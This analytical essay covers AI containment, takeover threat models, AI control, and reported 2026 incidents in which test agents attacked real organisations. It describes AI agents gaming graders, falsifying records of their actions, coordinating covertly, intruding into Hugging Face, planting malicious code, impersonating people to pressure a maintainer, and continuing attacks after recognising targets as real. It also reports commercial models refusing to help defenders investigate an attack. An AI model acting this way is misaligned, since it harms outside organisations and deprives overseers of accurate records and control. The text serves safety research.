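Containment capacity is defined as a single level, but the same AI model can be above or below that level. Suppose one company runs a misaligned model on a server with no network connection, while another gives an identical copy administrator rights over ten thousand machines. Both copies would get the same score on any test of ability, but the second would be far harder to remove. So the level depends on the circumstances of both attacker and defender, not just the model's intelligence, and those circumstances can change quickly.

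### What moves the level

The most obvious factor is skill, since a system that can find flaws in software, win people's trust and follow a plan for several weeks is harder to stop than one that can only write code. Access determines how much of that skill the system can use, because one that already has a cloud provider's passwords doesn't need to break in. The number of copies matters too, because copies can work in parallel and people have to find every one. How much infrastructure depends on the system also matters. If a hospital group sends all its drug orders through an AI system, switching it off could kill patients, so managers will hesitate. Gruetzemacher therefore sorts hostile systems by entrenchment as well as capability.

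People can raise containment capacity by noticing trouble sooner, responding faster, and using other AI systems they have good reason to trust. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes the capacity to intervene as a practical ability to detect, locate and interrupt a dangerous process, and treats it as a function of six variables. Control can become difficult well before shutdown becomes impossible. Once AI systems work throughout many institutions, stopping them may take coordinated action, alternatives that don't depend on them, and a clear idea of which consequences a shutdown could still prevent.

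The effect of each factor depends largely on the others. A highly capable system with no access can do little, and excellent monitoring is of little use to people without the authority to switch anything off. One careless decision about permissions can therefore put a system beyond containment, even if nobody has trained a new model.

### How a small difference can decide the outcome

Suppose a hostile system spreads from a single foothold, which is a machine or account from which a copy can run or come back. If the number of footholds doubles every d hours and people notice after D hours, there are 2^(D/d) of them by then. If people notice after 48 hours, a system that doubles every 12 hours has 16 footholds, and one that spreads four times as fast, doubling every 3 hours, has about 65,000. The number depends only on the ratio D/d, so people who noticed the faster system after 12 hours would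 also find 16.

They then have to remove footholds faster than the system gains them. Suppose they clear the remaining footholds at a rate of 10% an hour, and growth and removal are both continuous. If the footholds double every 12 hours, they grow at 5.8% an hour, and people clear all 16 in under three days. If they double every 3 hours, they grow at 23% an hour, and their number keeps rising.

Recovery fails if a system's footholds double faster than once every 6.9 hours. A system whose footholds double every 7.5 hours has about 84 when people notice it, and they remove the last one about 24 days later. A system that spreads only 15% faster, doubling every 6.5 hours, has about 170 when people notice it, and thirty days later it has about 20,000.

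A more capable system would probably be better at spreading, hiding and resisting removal all at once. Suppose the system that doubles every 12 hours becomes 25% better at each. It now doubles every 9.6 hours, people notice it after 60 hours, and they clear 8% of its footholds an hour. It has 76 footholds at detection instead of 16, and removal outpaces growth by less than one percentage point an hour. After another 25% improvement in each ability, the system spreads faster than people can remove it.

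Assuming that people clear a fixed share of footholds each hour is generous, because it means they work faster when there is more to do. A real team might be able to clear at most 100 an hour. It could then recover only if the system was gaining fewer than 100 an hour when the team started. A system that doubles its footholds every five hours reaches that rate when it has about 720 of them, after roughly 47.5 hours. Noticing at 48 hours instead of 47 would therefore turn a slow recovery into a failure.

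The copies that survive a clean-up may be the hardest to find. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that copies that evade detection better, earn money more efficiently or resist interference would replace the others, and that this could lead to a "point of no return". Suppose a system doubling every 12 hours has 10,000 footholds, of which people can clear 9,900 at 10% an hour and the other 100 at only 5%. The total falls to a little over 300 in about five days, which could be mistaken for success, because the harder group grows throughout and reaches about 1,400 after two weeks.

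These figures show that where growth and removal compete, a modest improvement in either AI capability or defence can decide whether people recover. They don't predict how an AI system would spread, because real outbreaks slow down as they run out of vulnerable machines, and cutting off a network can isolate thousands of footholds at once.

### When AI systems build the defences

If AI systems help people detect and remove hostile ones, progress in AI can strengthen both the attackers and the defenders. The defenders keep pace only if the systems that build their tools are trustworthy. In 2026 EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, published a mathematical model of this problem, written mainly by David Johnston with substantial help from AI.

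The model divides the AI labour that goes into building new AI into two pools. Cooperative labour tends to improve oversight and to produce successors that do the same. Uncooperative labour makes future systems harder to oversee and correct, and passes that tendency on to them. Johnston avoids the word "misaligned" because people use it in so many senses. In practice, he counts behaviour as uncooperative if later, better audits of the same system would flag it.

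| Rate or starting value | Central estimate | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Uncooperative share of AI labour today | 5% | Observed misbehaviour of about 2.5%, assuming that monitors catch half |
| Leakage: cooperative labour that accidentally produces uncooperative systems | About 6% | Calibrated to match today's share |
| Self-propagation of uncooperative labour, relative to cooperative | Equal | A starting assumption |
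| Time for known misbehaviour to fall by half | About four months | Audit scores in five of the AI company Anthropic's model reports |
| Skill and effort at evasion, relative to monitoring | 2 to 1 | Judgement, with little evidence |

Let U be the uncooperative share of AI labour, k the leakage rate, a the relative self-propagation rate and x the share of misbehaviour that developers have both found and fixed. Once AI has reduced human labour to a negligible part of the total, the amount of new uncooperative labour is proportional to

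(1 − x)[k(1 − U) + aU].

The first term in the square brackets is leakage from cooperative labour, and the second is uncooperative labour reproducing itself. Fixes reduce both. U rises when the uncooperative share of new labour is above U, and falls when it is below. Leakage runs only from cooperative to uncooperative labour, because neglect can make a system less cooperative but is unlikely to make it more cooperative.

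At present x is about 28% on the central estimates. If it stayed there, the equations would give a long-run uncooperative share of about 16%. But uncooperative labour also develops ways to evade monitoring, which lowers x to about 19% and raises the long-run share to about 25%. Johnston treats any share above 10% as high-risk, though he admits that this threshold is somewhat arbitrary. When he drew the uncertain rates at random from wide ranges, the share stayed below 10% in 35% of the simulated worlds.

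Starting with a cleaner pool or more careful human developers helps only briefly, because the share drifts back to the same level. Keeping it under 10% in the central case requires halving leakage, making uncooperative labour reproduce about 30% less effectively, tripling monitoring, or delivering fixes six times as fast. Even extremely fast fixes leave the share at about 8%, because developers can't fix what they haven't found.

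The result also depends on treating all current misbehaviour as if it spread to later AIs. Johnston calibrates the model this way because he expects more misbehaviour to spread in future, but a coding agent that cheats on a test usually does nothing to make its successors cheat. If only a tenth of misbehaviour spreads, the uncooperative share ends up at around 1.5% rather than 25%. The forecast is therefore weak evidence about where AI development is heading. The comparison between possible remedies is more useful, though it too depends on rates that nobody has measured well.

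In the central case, the uncooperative share passes 10% about 1.4 years after AI contributes as much as people do to building AI, and doesn't pass 20% for several more years, so there is no sudden handover of control. Of the simulated worlds that end above 20%, a quarter pass that level much faster, within about five months of AI matching the human contribution. The speed of AI progress changes these dates but not the path, because the model measures time in doublings of AI labour.

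Johnston says this change is gradual partly because he assumes the rates stay constant. He also tried to reproduce AI 2027, a published scenario in which one generation of AI is suddenly far more hostile than the last, by raising leakage to 90%. The share then rose abruptly towards total takeover, and keeping it to just over 10% took about thirty times as much monitoring and fixing.

A path can also be smooth over time and still depend sharply on its starting conditions. Halving leakage moves the central case from high risk to below the threshold, even though neither path changes suddenly. People might pass the point where recovery is likely without noticing. Observed misbehaviour gives some warning. If it is no higher than today when AI matches the human contribution, 60% of the simulated worlds end well, compared with 29% if it is higher. But for every good path, there is a bad path whose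 observed misbehaviour stays within two percentage points of the good path's indefinitely.

The model doesn't estimate q because it doesn't cover an attempt to take power. Johnston considers it unreliable once uncooperative labour becomes a serious rival, since that labour might then attack the cooperative pool directly. The model is better evidence about whether people will have trustworthy help when a serious failure happens than about whether they would survive one.

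### One system or many

Containment also depends on how many systems people face at once. In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024), Joe Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, distinguishes four kinds of decisive strategic advantage. AI systems have such an advantage if they could disempower humanity by trying to.

| Kind of advantage | How people would lose power | Carlsmith's view of avoiding it |
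|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One system takes over without help from others | Possible if the rest of the world stays strong enough relative to each system |
| Coordination | Several systems agree to take over together | Harder, because people will probably need some AI systems to restrain others |
| Short-term correlation | Many systems seek power within a short period, without an agreement | Harder still, because stopping them from communicating doesn't prevent it |
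| Long-term correlation | Many systems seek power over a long period, without an agreement | Easier than short-term correlation, because people have more time to correct each case |

In his assessments, he assumes that people will use superhuman AI systems throughout the economy, and he thinks they should still try to ensure that no single system could ever take over. This would require power to stay widely spread and defensive technology to keep improving. A system that could rapidly copy or improve itself would make both much harder.

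In his example of correlation, one system escapes from a laboratory and starts copying itself on servers in one country, and another later does the same elsewhere. Neither system needs any information about the other. If the escapes are six months apart, people may have dealt with the first before the second begins, but if they are days apart, people may have to deal with both at once.

Two AI systems are unlikely to escape in the same week by coincidence, but a common cause could make this more likely. A war or natural disaster might give many systems a better chance of success at once. One system's attempt might also prompt others to act, either to gain a share if it succeeds or to avoid tighter controls if it fails. Carlsmith quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who expects that an unrecoverable failure of this kind would probably happen during a period of heightened vulnerability,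 such as a conflict between states. A war could therefore make it impossible to contain AI systems that humans could contain in a quieter year.

There may also be no single moment when a system gains a decisive strategic advantage. Carlsmith notes that any takeover attempt has some probability of success, and that people may build a series of systems, each more likely to succeed than the last.

### Whether AI systems would check one another

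This typology helps in judging a popular reply to the objection, that many AI systems would keep one another in check. On this view, if one tried to seize power, others would stop it, as police stop criminals and alliances deter invaders. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) considers the possibility of a fairly stable equilibrium in which several AI systems compete and cooperate, rather than one dominating. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* argues more confidently that powerful agents with different goals overwhelmingly end up helping one another, avoiding conflict or ignoring one another, and that none of these outcomes is catastrophic.

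The reply is strongest when the danger comes from one system acting alone. A superhuman hacker is much less dangerous if equally capable systems are defending the networks it attacks. But if people can restrain system A only with the help of systems B, C and D, all four together may be strong enough to take over. The more people rely on other systems to restrain A, the more their safety depends on those systems not cooperating with it.

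The systems might still be unable to cooperate, if they had no private way to communicate or no reason to trust each other's promises. Carlsmith thinks preventing coordination could be an important defence against somewhat superhuman systems, but would be difficult against highly superhuman ones that deal with each other in ways people can't follow. People could also rely less on AI agents by using software that has no goals of its own and technology whose properties they can verify.

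The number of independent systems is also easy to overestimate. Carlsmith counts copies of a model as one agent if they share the same goals for the world, and includes successors trained to have those goals. A company that assigns a thousand copies of a model to watch a thousand others may therefore have no independent check. Two models from different companies are better checks on each other, but they may still fail together if a crisis gives both a reason to seek power.

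Under the plan, each superintelligence hesitates to attack people because an attack would upset an orderly arrangement that also protects it. Yudkowsky replies in a footnote to *Irretrievability* that superintelligences could negotiate a new arrangement that was nearly Pareto-optimal, meaning that hardly any change could benefit one of them without harming another. He sees no reason for that bargain to spare the Earth or its sunlight if nobody knew how to align any of them, because together they could gain more by using both. *AGI Ruin* similarly predicts that twenty superintelligences with different goals would cooperate with each other but not with humanity.

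Suppose two equally powerful AI systems each control 45% of the world's resources and people control the remaining 10%. If the systems fought, both would lose a great deal. If they agreed to split people's share, each would have 50%, so wanting to avoid war with each other gives them no reason to leave people alone. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, European powers agreed on rules for claiming African territory without fighting one another, and no African state took part.

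The agreement in this example would stop being attractive if each system would lose more than 5% of the world's resources by taking people's share, if neither could trust the other to keep its word, or if one of them cared what happened to people. Yudkowsky rules out all three by assuming that the systems are far more capable than people, excellent negotiators and entirely misaligned. Systems only slightly beyond what people could contain unaided might still need human-run data centres and be unable to make binding promises reliably, so people would have something to offer or withhold. In that range, competition between AI systems could raise containment capacity considerably. Far above it, the reply depends on at least one powerful system being trustworthy, and severity bounding was supposed to make the problem of building trustworthy systems less urgent.

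Yudkowsky also points out that even a good plan for balancing AI systems against each other doesn't give people another chance if the balance fails. This concerns the consequences of failure rather than its probability, and a balance that worked would still lower q.

### A step, a steep curve or a wide band

As AI systems become more capable, q could jump from nearly zero to nearly one at a particular level, climb quickly over a narrow range, or rise slowly over a wide one. All three patterns are possible with the team that can remove 100 footholds an hour. For any doubling time, there is a latest moment at which people can notice the system and still recover. A system that doubles every 12 hours reaches it about 129 hours after it starts spreading, and one that doubles every 3 hours reaches it after about 26. The chance of failing to recover is the chance that people notice the system after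 that moment.

| Doubling time | People always notice after 48 hours | Any time from 36 to 60 hours is equally likely | Highly variable, with an average of 48 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 0% | 0% | 0.3% |
| 12 hours | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| 6 hours | 0% | 6% | 30% |
| 5 hours | 100% | 52% | 37% |
| 4 hours | 100% | 97% | 47% |
| 3 hours | 100% | 100% | 58% |

The last column assumes an exponential distribution, in which the chance of noticing the system in the next hour is the same however long it has been spreading. The three columns differ only in how much the detection time varies, and more variation replaces a single cutoff with a wide range of capability levels at which recovery may or may not succeed. In reality, almost everything else would vary too, including the system's access, the team's size, the number of systems involved and whether there is a war. Incidents involving very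 similar models could therefore end very differently.

Detection is also often slower than 48 hours. EleutherAI cites computer security figures showing that the typical time to detect an intrusion fell from about 205 days to about 11 over a decade. After 11 days, even a system that doubled its footholds only once a day would have 2,048 of them. In the same figures, organisations detected only about 43% of intrusions themselves, and that share hardly changed.

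Across the failures that might happen in a given year, q therefore seems most likely to rise gradually over a wide band of capability. Recovery from a single incident can still depend on a narrow threshold, and q could rise more steeply if a new generation of AI systems improved suddenly at many things at once. A wide band also differs from a sharp step at an unknown level, because people could recover from every failure below the step and still have no warning that they couldn't recover from the next model's failures. In a wide band, near misses would become more common as AI systems improved, so it would be worth recording how close each failure came to being unrecoverable.

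If q rises as a step, the objection holds only above the step. Severity bounding could then be the main strategy for weaker systems, if people knew where the step was and stopped before it. If q rises along a steep curve, the advice is almost the same, but the safety margin should be larger because the danger starts slightly earlier. In both cases it is important to measure capability, which is hard to do precisely.

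With a wide band, no single level marks the end of recovery, but this helps severity bounding less than it might seem, because the yearly risk of a takeover becomes intolerable long before most failures are unrecoverable. In the last column of the table, people recover from 93% of failures by a system that doubles every 12 hours. If one such failure happens every five years, the chance of avoiding a takeover for fifty years is about 49%.

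Halving the average detection time to 24 hours cuts q from 7% to about 0.5% for that system and raises the chance of surviving fifty years to about 95%. For a system that doubles every 3 hours, the same improvement cuts q only from 58% to 33%, and the chance of surviving fifty years is still below 5%. In a wide band, the objection is therefore that the same improvement in detection lowers the chance of a takeover by a smaller proportion as systems become more capable.

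## What the contained failures of 2026 show

Until 2026, anyone estimating how long people would take to notice an AI system attacking real computers had to use figures from ordinary computer crime. That summer, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which evaluates advanced models, each discovered that models had attacked real targets during its cybersecurity tests. The testers had switched off some of the usual safeguards to see what the models could do. Containment failed or was missing in every case, but people could always stop the systems.

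### The attack on Hugging Face

In early July OpenAI was running a test in which AI agents try to break into flawed software. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and without internet access, but some had tasks that nobody could solve, and many of those agents began looking for ways to cheat. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files through a message board that one of them had started. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and OpenAI gave the team over a thousand transcripts. Hugging Face had concluded that the agents were after the test's answers, but the investigators think the agents mainly wanted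 to learn how the test's automatic marking worked so that they could fool it.

OpenAI's technical report dates the break-in to July 11. In under 13 hours, the agents went from a single machine to administrator-level access across several groups of Hugging Face's computers. They took passwords and keys and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no sign that they changed any public model or dataset. The company's later timeline, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), lists five datasets, apparently connected with the tests, as the only customer content they opened.

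Hugging Face ended the attack on July 13 by cutting off network access. Several alarms had gone off earlier, but nobody had connected them, according to a summary by the technology company noze, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Hugging Face may have been lucky. Around the start of July 12, a large fraction of the agents' runs ended at the same moment, including those of all the main coordinators that Wijk and colleagues identified, and the investigators don't know why. The attack was already weakening when Hugging Face shut it out, so it is hard to say how the company would have done against all 700.

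OpenAI was the only party that could switch the agents off, and it was slow to find out that they had attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16, and the next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether any of its own data was affected. On July 19 an alarm alerted OpenAI to agents breaking into its research systems. While investigating, it found some stolen Hugging Face login details, and on July 20 it asked Hugging Face to cancel them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because its attacker had used them.

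### Anthropic's three incidents and AISI's 122 runs

OpenAI's public disclosure on July 21 prompted Anthropic to review its own tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), models had gained access to the systems of three real organisations in six of 141,006 runs. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing company had left the models connected, so they didn't have to escape from anything.

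Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three models involved, did the most damage. It took login details from one company and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In all four of its runs it eventually recognised that the company was real, but this never made it stop. In two of those runs it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise.

The second model, Claude Mythos 5, put malicious software in a public library that programmers download from. Early in the run, it correctly wrote in its reasoning that this would be unacceptable on the real internet. It then concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. The software was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems before the library's automatic security removed it. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used login details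 stolen from it to get further into the company's systems.

The third model, an unreleased research system, broke into another organisation's application and stopped by itself after concluding that the target was real. Anthropic identified all three incidents by July 24 and contacted the organisations on July 27. The two it managed to reach had not noticed the incidents.

Anthropic regards these incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That fairly describes the open internet connection. It is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which continued after recognising that it was attacking somebody's real systems. Anthropic itself says that the lengths Mythos 5 went to fell short of ideal behaviour.

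AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access, because a human attacker would have it. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of these runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one run.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to pressure one of the project's maintainers, and when someone challenged the code in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A maintainer refused the code. On July 28 AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic leaving one of its machines, and within about an hour it stopped every run. AISI has found no resulting harm in the outside world, but it says the margin was narrow in several cases because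 the outcome depended on somebody being alert rather than on a reliable technical barrier.

### How long people took to notice

An AI agent also gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on June 18. The Australian government learned of it 12 weeks later, on September 10. That delay is counted to when the victim found out, which can be much later than when the developer did. The delays in the other cases also depend on which events mark the start and end.

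| From | Until | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Agents enter Hugging Face, July 11 | Hugging Face cuts them off, July 13 | 2 to 3 days |
| Agents enter Hugging Face, July 11 | OpenAI links the attack to its own agents, July 20 | 9 days |
| An OpenAI team sees agents using a message board and reaching the internet against the rules, around May 26 | OpenAI links the attack to its own agents, July 20 | About 8 weeks |
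| Anthropic's earliest incident, in April | Anthropic finds it, July 24 | 12 to 16 weeks |
| First unsanctioned action in AISI's test, July 25 | AISI notices, July 28 | About 3 days |
| Access to the Medicare portal, June 18 | The Australian government learns of it, September 10 | 12 weeks |

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion quickly compared with victims of ordinary computer crime, who typically take about 11 days. But it could protect only its own network. Other agents were still running at OpenAI, and on July 19 some of them gained administrator control of a cluster there. Recovery depends most on how soon somebody who can switch the system off understands what it is doing. This took nine days for the Hugging Face attack and at least 12 weeks for Anthropic's earliest incident, which would probably have taken longer if OpenAI hadn't published its own failure.

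Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warnings well before the attack and failed to act on them. On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity. Staff traced it to the cybersecurity test but advised that there was no need to stop the run. On July 5, after agents had overloaded a service they shared, a second alarm led staff to discover that the agents had administrator-level control of it. Staff took the service offline, cancelled the agents' login details and blocked the routes they had used. The leaders responsible for incident response still didn't realise that the agents were communicating, or why that mattered. Cybersecurity tests restarted on July 7, and the next day the agents had a new message board.

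Halving the time to the first alarm would have helped little, because the staff who received the alarm misjudged what it meant. Calculations in which recovery starts as soon as people detect an attack are too optimistic for cases like this one.

OpenAI's clean-up also took several attempts. On July 19, agents running a different model found keys that the earlier attack had left behind and used them to regain administrator access. By July 23, staff reported that they had shut down everything that used the family of models behind the attack, but on July 29 they found a little-used version still running. The company took nine days from July 20 to account for the models on its own computers. Finding copies that a hostile system had hidden on other people's computers would be much harder.

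The attack's spread also shows the risk of relying too heavily on simple models, such as one in which an attacker's footholds double at a steady rate. According to noze, an old configuration mistake let the agents take control of several Hugging Face clusters at once with a single stolen credential. An attacker may make little progress for a day and then gain most of a network within minutes. The number of machines it controls can therefore be a poor guide to how much time the defenders have left.

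Hugging Face needed AI to recover from the attack. Its monitoring used language models to pick out important signals, and AI agents then worked through a log of more than 17,000 events in hours, which the company says would usually take days. The commercial models it tried first refused to help because they couldn't tell someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. The company switched to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. A defender without such a model ready would have had less capacity to contain the attack that weekend, even though equally capable models existed.

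### How much the recoveries prove

These incidents support the basic case for severity bounding, because people recovered even though containment failed. Hugging Face and OpenAI stopped the agents, rebuilt the affected machines and changed their procedures, and OpenAI later paused some training and shelved a planned release. They recovered despite misjudged alarms, an incomplete clean-up and a response that began over a weekend, which suggests that the systems were well below containment capacity.

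The fact that the failures of 2026 were contained doesn't prove that the agents were within human ability to contain, because that ability concerns systems that are trying to stay in control, and these agents were trying to pass tests. An agent that is only trying to get a good mark has little reason to hide a copy of itself for later. OpenAI found that its agents had sometimes tried to fool automatic graders but found little evidence that they had tried to thwart human reviewers. Anthropic says that none of its models tried to copy itself out of the test or deliberately escape.

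The incidents are therefore mainly evidence about u in the formula q = sw + (1 − s)u, where u is the chance that a failure without scheming ends in takeover. They suggest that u was low for systems like these. The objection to severity bounding rests mostly on w, the chance that a scheming system takes over once it acts. The incidents provide almost no evidence about w, because no system is known to have been scheming for power.

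Some of the agents' behaviour would be more worrying in a hostile system. Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they examined, that agents had falsified the record of their own actions. The falsifications they found were small tests, and the agents said they were trying to fool the marking system. But the investigators can't rule out that they missed others, and they had to rely for much of the reading on AI agents they describe as often unreliable. People need accurate records to work out what a system has done and whether they have removed it, so a system that can corrupt those records has already begun to undermine their ability to recover.

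The incident is also discouraging for anyone who hopes that AI systems will restrain one another. When the attack began, 533 agents had been using the message board for at least four hours, and over 90% of them quickly joined in. They recognised that it was outside their task and unethical, but reasoned that it would help the group. Two models took part, but both came from one company and all the agents were trying to pass the same test, so this is only modest evidence about rival superintelligences. It does show that agents can cooperate on a large scale even when their developer intends to keep them apart.

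The number of recoveries is weak evidence that escalation is unlikely. If we treat the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic's three incidents and AISI's test as five independent failures with the same escalation probability, q, there would be about a one in twenty chance of recovering from all five even if q were 45%. Even fifty recoveries in a row would only rule out values above about 6% by the same standard. The reason to doubt that q was close to 45% in July is what the agents were trying to do, not the number of recoveries.

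The known cases aren't a random sample either. Hugging Face found its intruder because it was watching for one, AISI's agent used a network that made its traffic stand out, and Anthropic searched only after OpenAI's announcement. If two of Anthropic's three victims noticed nothing, there may well be other victims who still don't know. A system that was better at hiding would be less likely to appear in the record, so the discovered failures probably make AI systems look easier to detect than they are. A record of recovered failures also could not include a takeover, however common takeovers were.

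For the same reason, we can't tell from the reports how often such failures happen. Anthropic found that a model had broken into real systems in 0.004% of its runs. AISI's figure was 8%, but it also included unsuccessful attempts. Its agents had open internet access and a hard task, and in some runs a configuration error made the task look impossible without breaking the rules. Neither percentage is an estimate of the failure rate, f, for AI systems in ordinary use.

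The recovery also depended on who was involved. OpenAI and Hugging Face were willing to share evidence, so they worked out within about a day that they were investigating the same attack. Schneier thinks there would have been an international crisis if the model had belonged to a Chinese company. Two governments that suspected each other of a deliberate attack might have taken much longer to exchange the same facts, and the agents would have kept running in the meantime.

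### Whether the lessons carry over to stronger systems

Even if the 2026 failures reveal little about whether people could survive a takeover attempt, they could help prevent one, because developers can study what went wrong and build the next system differently. In 2022 Paul Christiano replied to Yudkowsky's list of dangers by arguing that people will learn a lot about alignment from experiments and trial and error, as engineers do in other fields. He thought Yudkowsky often treated the claim that the first critical try has to succeed as if it meant that earlier tries teach nothing about alignment. The AI researcher Sam Marks, commenting on Christiano's reply, suggested that AI systems may start deceiving people before they are any good at it, which would give developers some chances to learn.

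Carlsmith also expects people to learn from failures that don't kill everyone, including failed takeover attempts. In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, he observes that people sometimes get difficult things right the first time, as with the moon landing, because they have practised in safer conditions that are similar enough to the real ones. He thinks a core part of the worry about AI is that no safer conditions will be similar enough, partly because AI systems might work against attempts to learn about their motives. Whether this worry is correct is a separate question from whether failure would be permanent.

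The events of July fit Marks's suggestion well. OpenAI's agents were trying to deceive the graders, and they wrote out their plans explicitly in their reasoning, where investigators could read them. Researchers could also trace some of the behaviour to training. In one training run, agents had received rewards for exploring parts of the system they were not supposed to touch, and they did so more often as the run continued. A developer who knows this can change the rewards.

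Yudkowsky agrees that people can learn from such failures, but he argues that they have to learn enough, which France failed to do between the wars. He doubts they will, because a system that can't take over has different incentives from one that can. A developer who corrects an agent caught cheating in a test may therefore learn little about a system that could take over.

Some defenders of trial and error call this a quantitative disagreement, because both sides accept that a critical try has to succeed and that earlier failures teach something. The two sides disagree about how much of the danger people can find and remove beforehand. For example, suppose a system at the critical level could have ten flaws, each fatal on its own and each with an independent 30% chance of being present.

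| Flaws that also appear in weaker systems, where developers fix them for good | Chance that the critical system has no fatal flaw |
|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 3% |
| 5 of 10 | 17% |
| 9 of 10 | 70% |
| 10 of 10 | 100% |

A developer who learns to fix five of the ten flaws becomes about six times as likely to succeed but will probably still fail. Christiano could reasonably say that the developer has learned a great deal, and Yudkowsky that it isn't enough. These numbers are invented, and no one knows what share of dangerous flaws show up early.

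More incidents don't necessarily increase that share. If a flaw appears only when a system has a realistic chance of winning, a thousand failures of weaker systems will not reveal it. A few well-studied failures might be enough if the flaw appears in a clumsy form first, as Marks expects. Some people who are hopeful about learning from failures add that even a flaw's late appearance has an advantage, because developers could use the earlier, better-behaved systems for much of the safety research. That would help only if the research made it possible to anticipate a problem that none of those systems had.

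Writing down what the 2026 failures imply about the next generation of models, before anybody tests it, could help narrow the disagreement. The lesson will have carried over if removing the rewards for out-of-bounds exploration also stops new models from cheating in unfamiliar situations, but not if they just find another way to cheat. OpenAI's repairs in early July were a small, discouraging example, since another message board appeared within days of the company blocking one. But those repairs changed the agents' surroundings, not how the company trained them, so they are weak evidence about whether better training would carry over.

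Two other results are more encouraging but inconclusive. Only the newest of Anthropic's three models stopped when it realised that its target was real, as one would expect if training is improving. But the three models faced different situations, and Anthropic warns against treating them as a controlled comparison. OpenAI reports that the agents that caused the incident can be more than a hundred times less likely to break into systems during the test when they work under the instructions and software that its customers use. However, a scheming system would also follow such instructions while it was too weak to win, so the result can't show how it would behave once it was strong enough.

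The investigation of the Hugging Face attack did not examine whether the agents would have done something more harmful in different circumstances, or whether the developer's planned fixes address the causes in training. METR wants independent investigators to examine both questions, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. If agents willing to attack a company for a test score refused to do anything that could injure people, that would be evidence of a limit that might survive in later models. If they refused only when they expected to be caught, that would support Yudkowsky's view.

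The most direct test would be to offer a model what looked like a real opportunity to take power and record whether it behaved differently. The model would have to believe the opportunity was real, and models are already unreliable at judging that. Mythos 5 mistook the actual internet for a simulation, and AISI still can't say with confidence when its agents understood that they were dealing with real people. Researchers can check a model's written reasoning for signs of what it believes. The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked hard to falsify the record of their actions but, according to Wijk and colleagues, showed no apparent interest in falsifying their reasoning. If a model learned to falsify its reasoning too, the test could become useless.

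## The reply from AI control

Tests may never reliably reveal what a model would do with a real chance to take power, so some researchers want safety that doesn't depend on knowing this. A bank can't tell which of its cashiers would steal a million pounds, but it can arrange its vaults and audits so that no cashier could get away with it. In *AI control*, developers likewise adopt measures to keep the use of an AI system safe even if the system is misaligned and works against them.

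The nonprofit Redwood Research developed AI control. Its standard, as quoted in Wentworth's *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025), is that AI companies' safeguards should avert disaster "even if the AIs are misaligned and intentionally try to subvert those safety measures". Redwood thinks that, for the first AI systems useful enough to transform research, companies could meet this standard without any fundamental breakthrough.

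Under a control strategy, the case for a system's safety rests on its abilities rather than its aims. The developer assumes the worst about what the system wants, then works out what it could do with its skills and access. If it couldn't cause a catastrophe even by trying, nobody has to trust it. Proponents of control therefore accept that a misaligned system may resist correction and wait until it can win, but they deny that it exceeds human ability to contain it. In the formula q = sw + (1 − s)u, alignment research lowers s, the share of serious failures that involve scheming, while control lowers w, the chance that a scheming system wins once it acts.

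Mark Xu, an alignment researcher, argues in *Alignment researchers should think hard about switching to working on AI Control* that control is much more tractable than alignment, partly because organisations have long experience of stopping insiders from stealing data and of guarding national secrets. That experience is useful, but governments with excellent security still lose secrets to spies. They survive most of those losses, but a developer might not survive the escape of a sufficiently capable system.

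### A limited range and a handover

Redwood's essay *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled* says that control alone would fail for "wildly superintelligent" systems. Control depends on a small enough gap in ability between the most capable AI systems and the workers people can trust, meaning humans and weaker AI systems. If the gap is too large, safety would have to come from alignment or from some way of understanding what happens inside the system. Buck Shlegeris, one of control's main proponents, thinks the techniques would probably still reduce the risk from "moderately superintelligent" systems, though he admits that the term is vague.

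Within its range, control is supposed to give developers time to use AI labour on alignment, security and better control for the next generation of systems. Xu doesn't think any single achievement has to be decisive, because many small contributions can add up to a large one.

The plan ends with people handing the problem of aligning superintelligence over to AI systems. One defender of control in the comments describes the goal as systems that are trustworthy and capable enough to replace every human working on safety, but that are not superintelligent. They would have to be wise and competently pursue people's interests in hard, open-ended work. This is much less demanding than aligning superintelligence first, because it only requires building AI researchers that are trustworthy and somewhat better than human ones.

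The plan works only if some AI systems are capable enough to do useful alignment research but still weak enough to contain. The systems also have to do the research honestly, or people at least have to be able to check it, since a scheming system might hold back its best ideas or sabotage the work. EleutherAI's model of AI labour, in which uncooperative systems help to build more uncooperative systems, describes how this second condition could fail without any dramatic event for people to notice.

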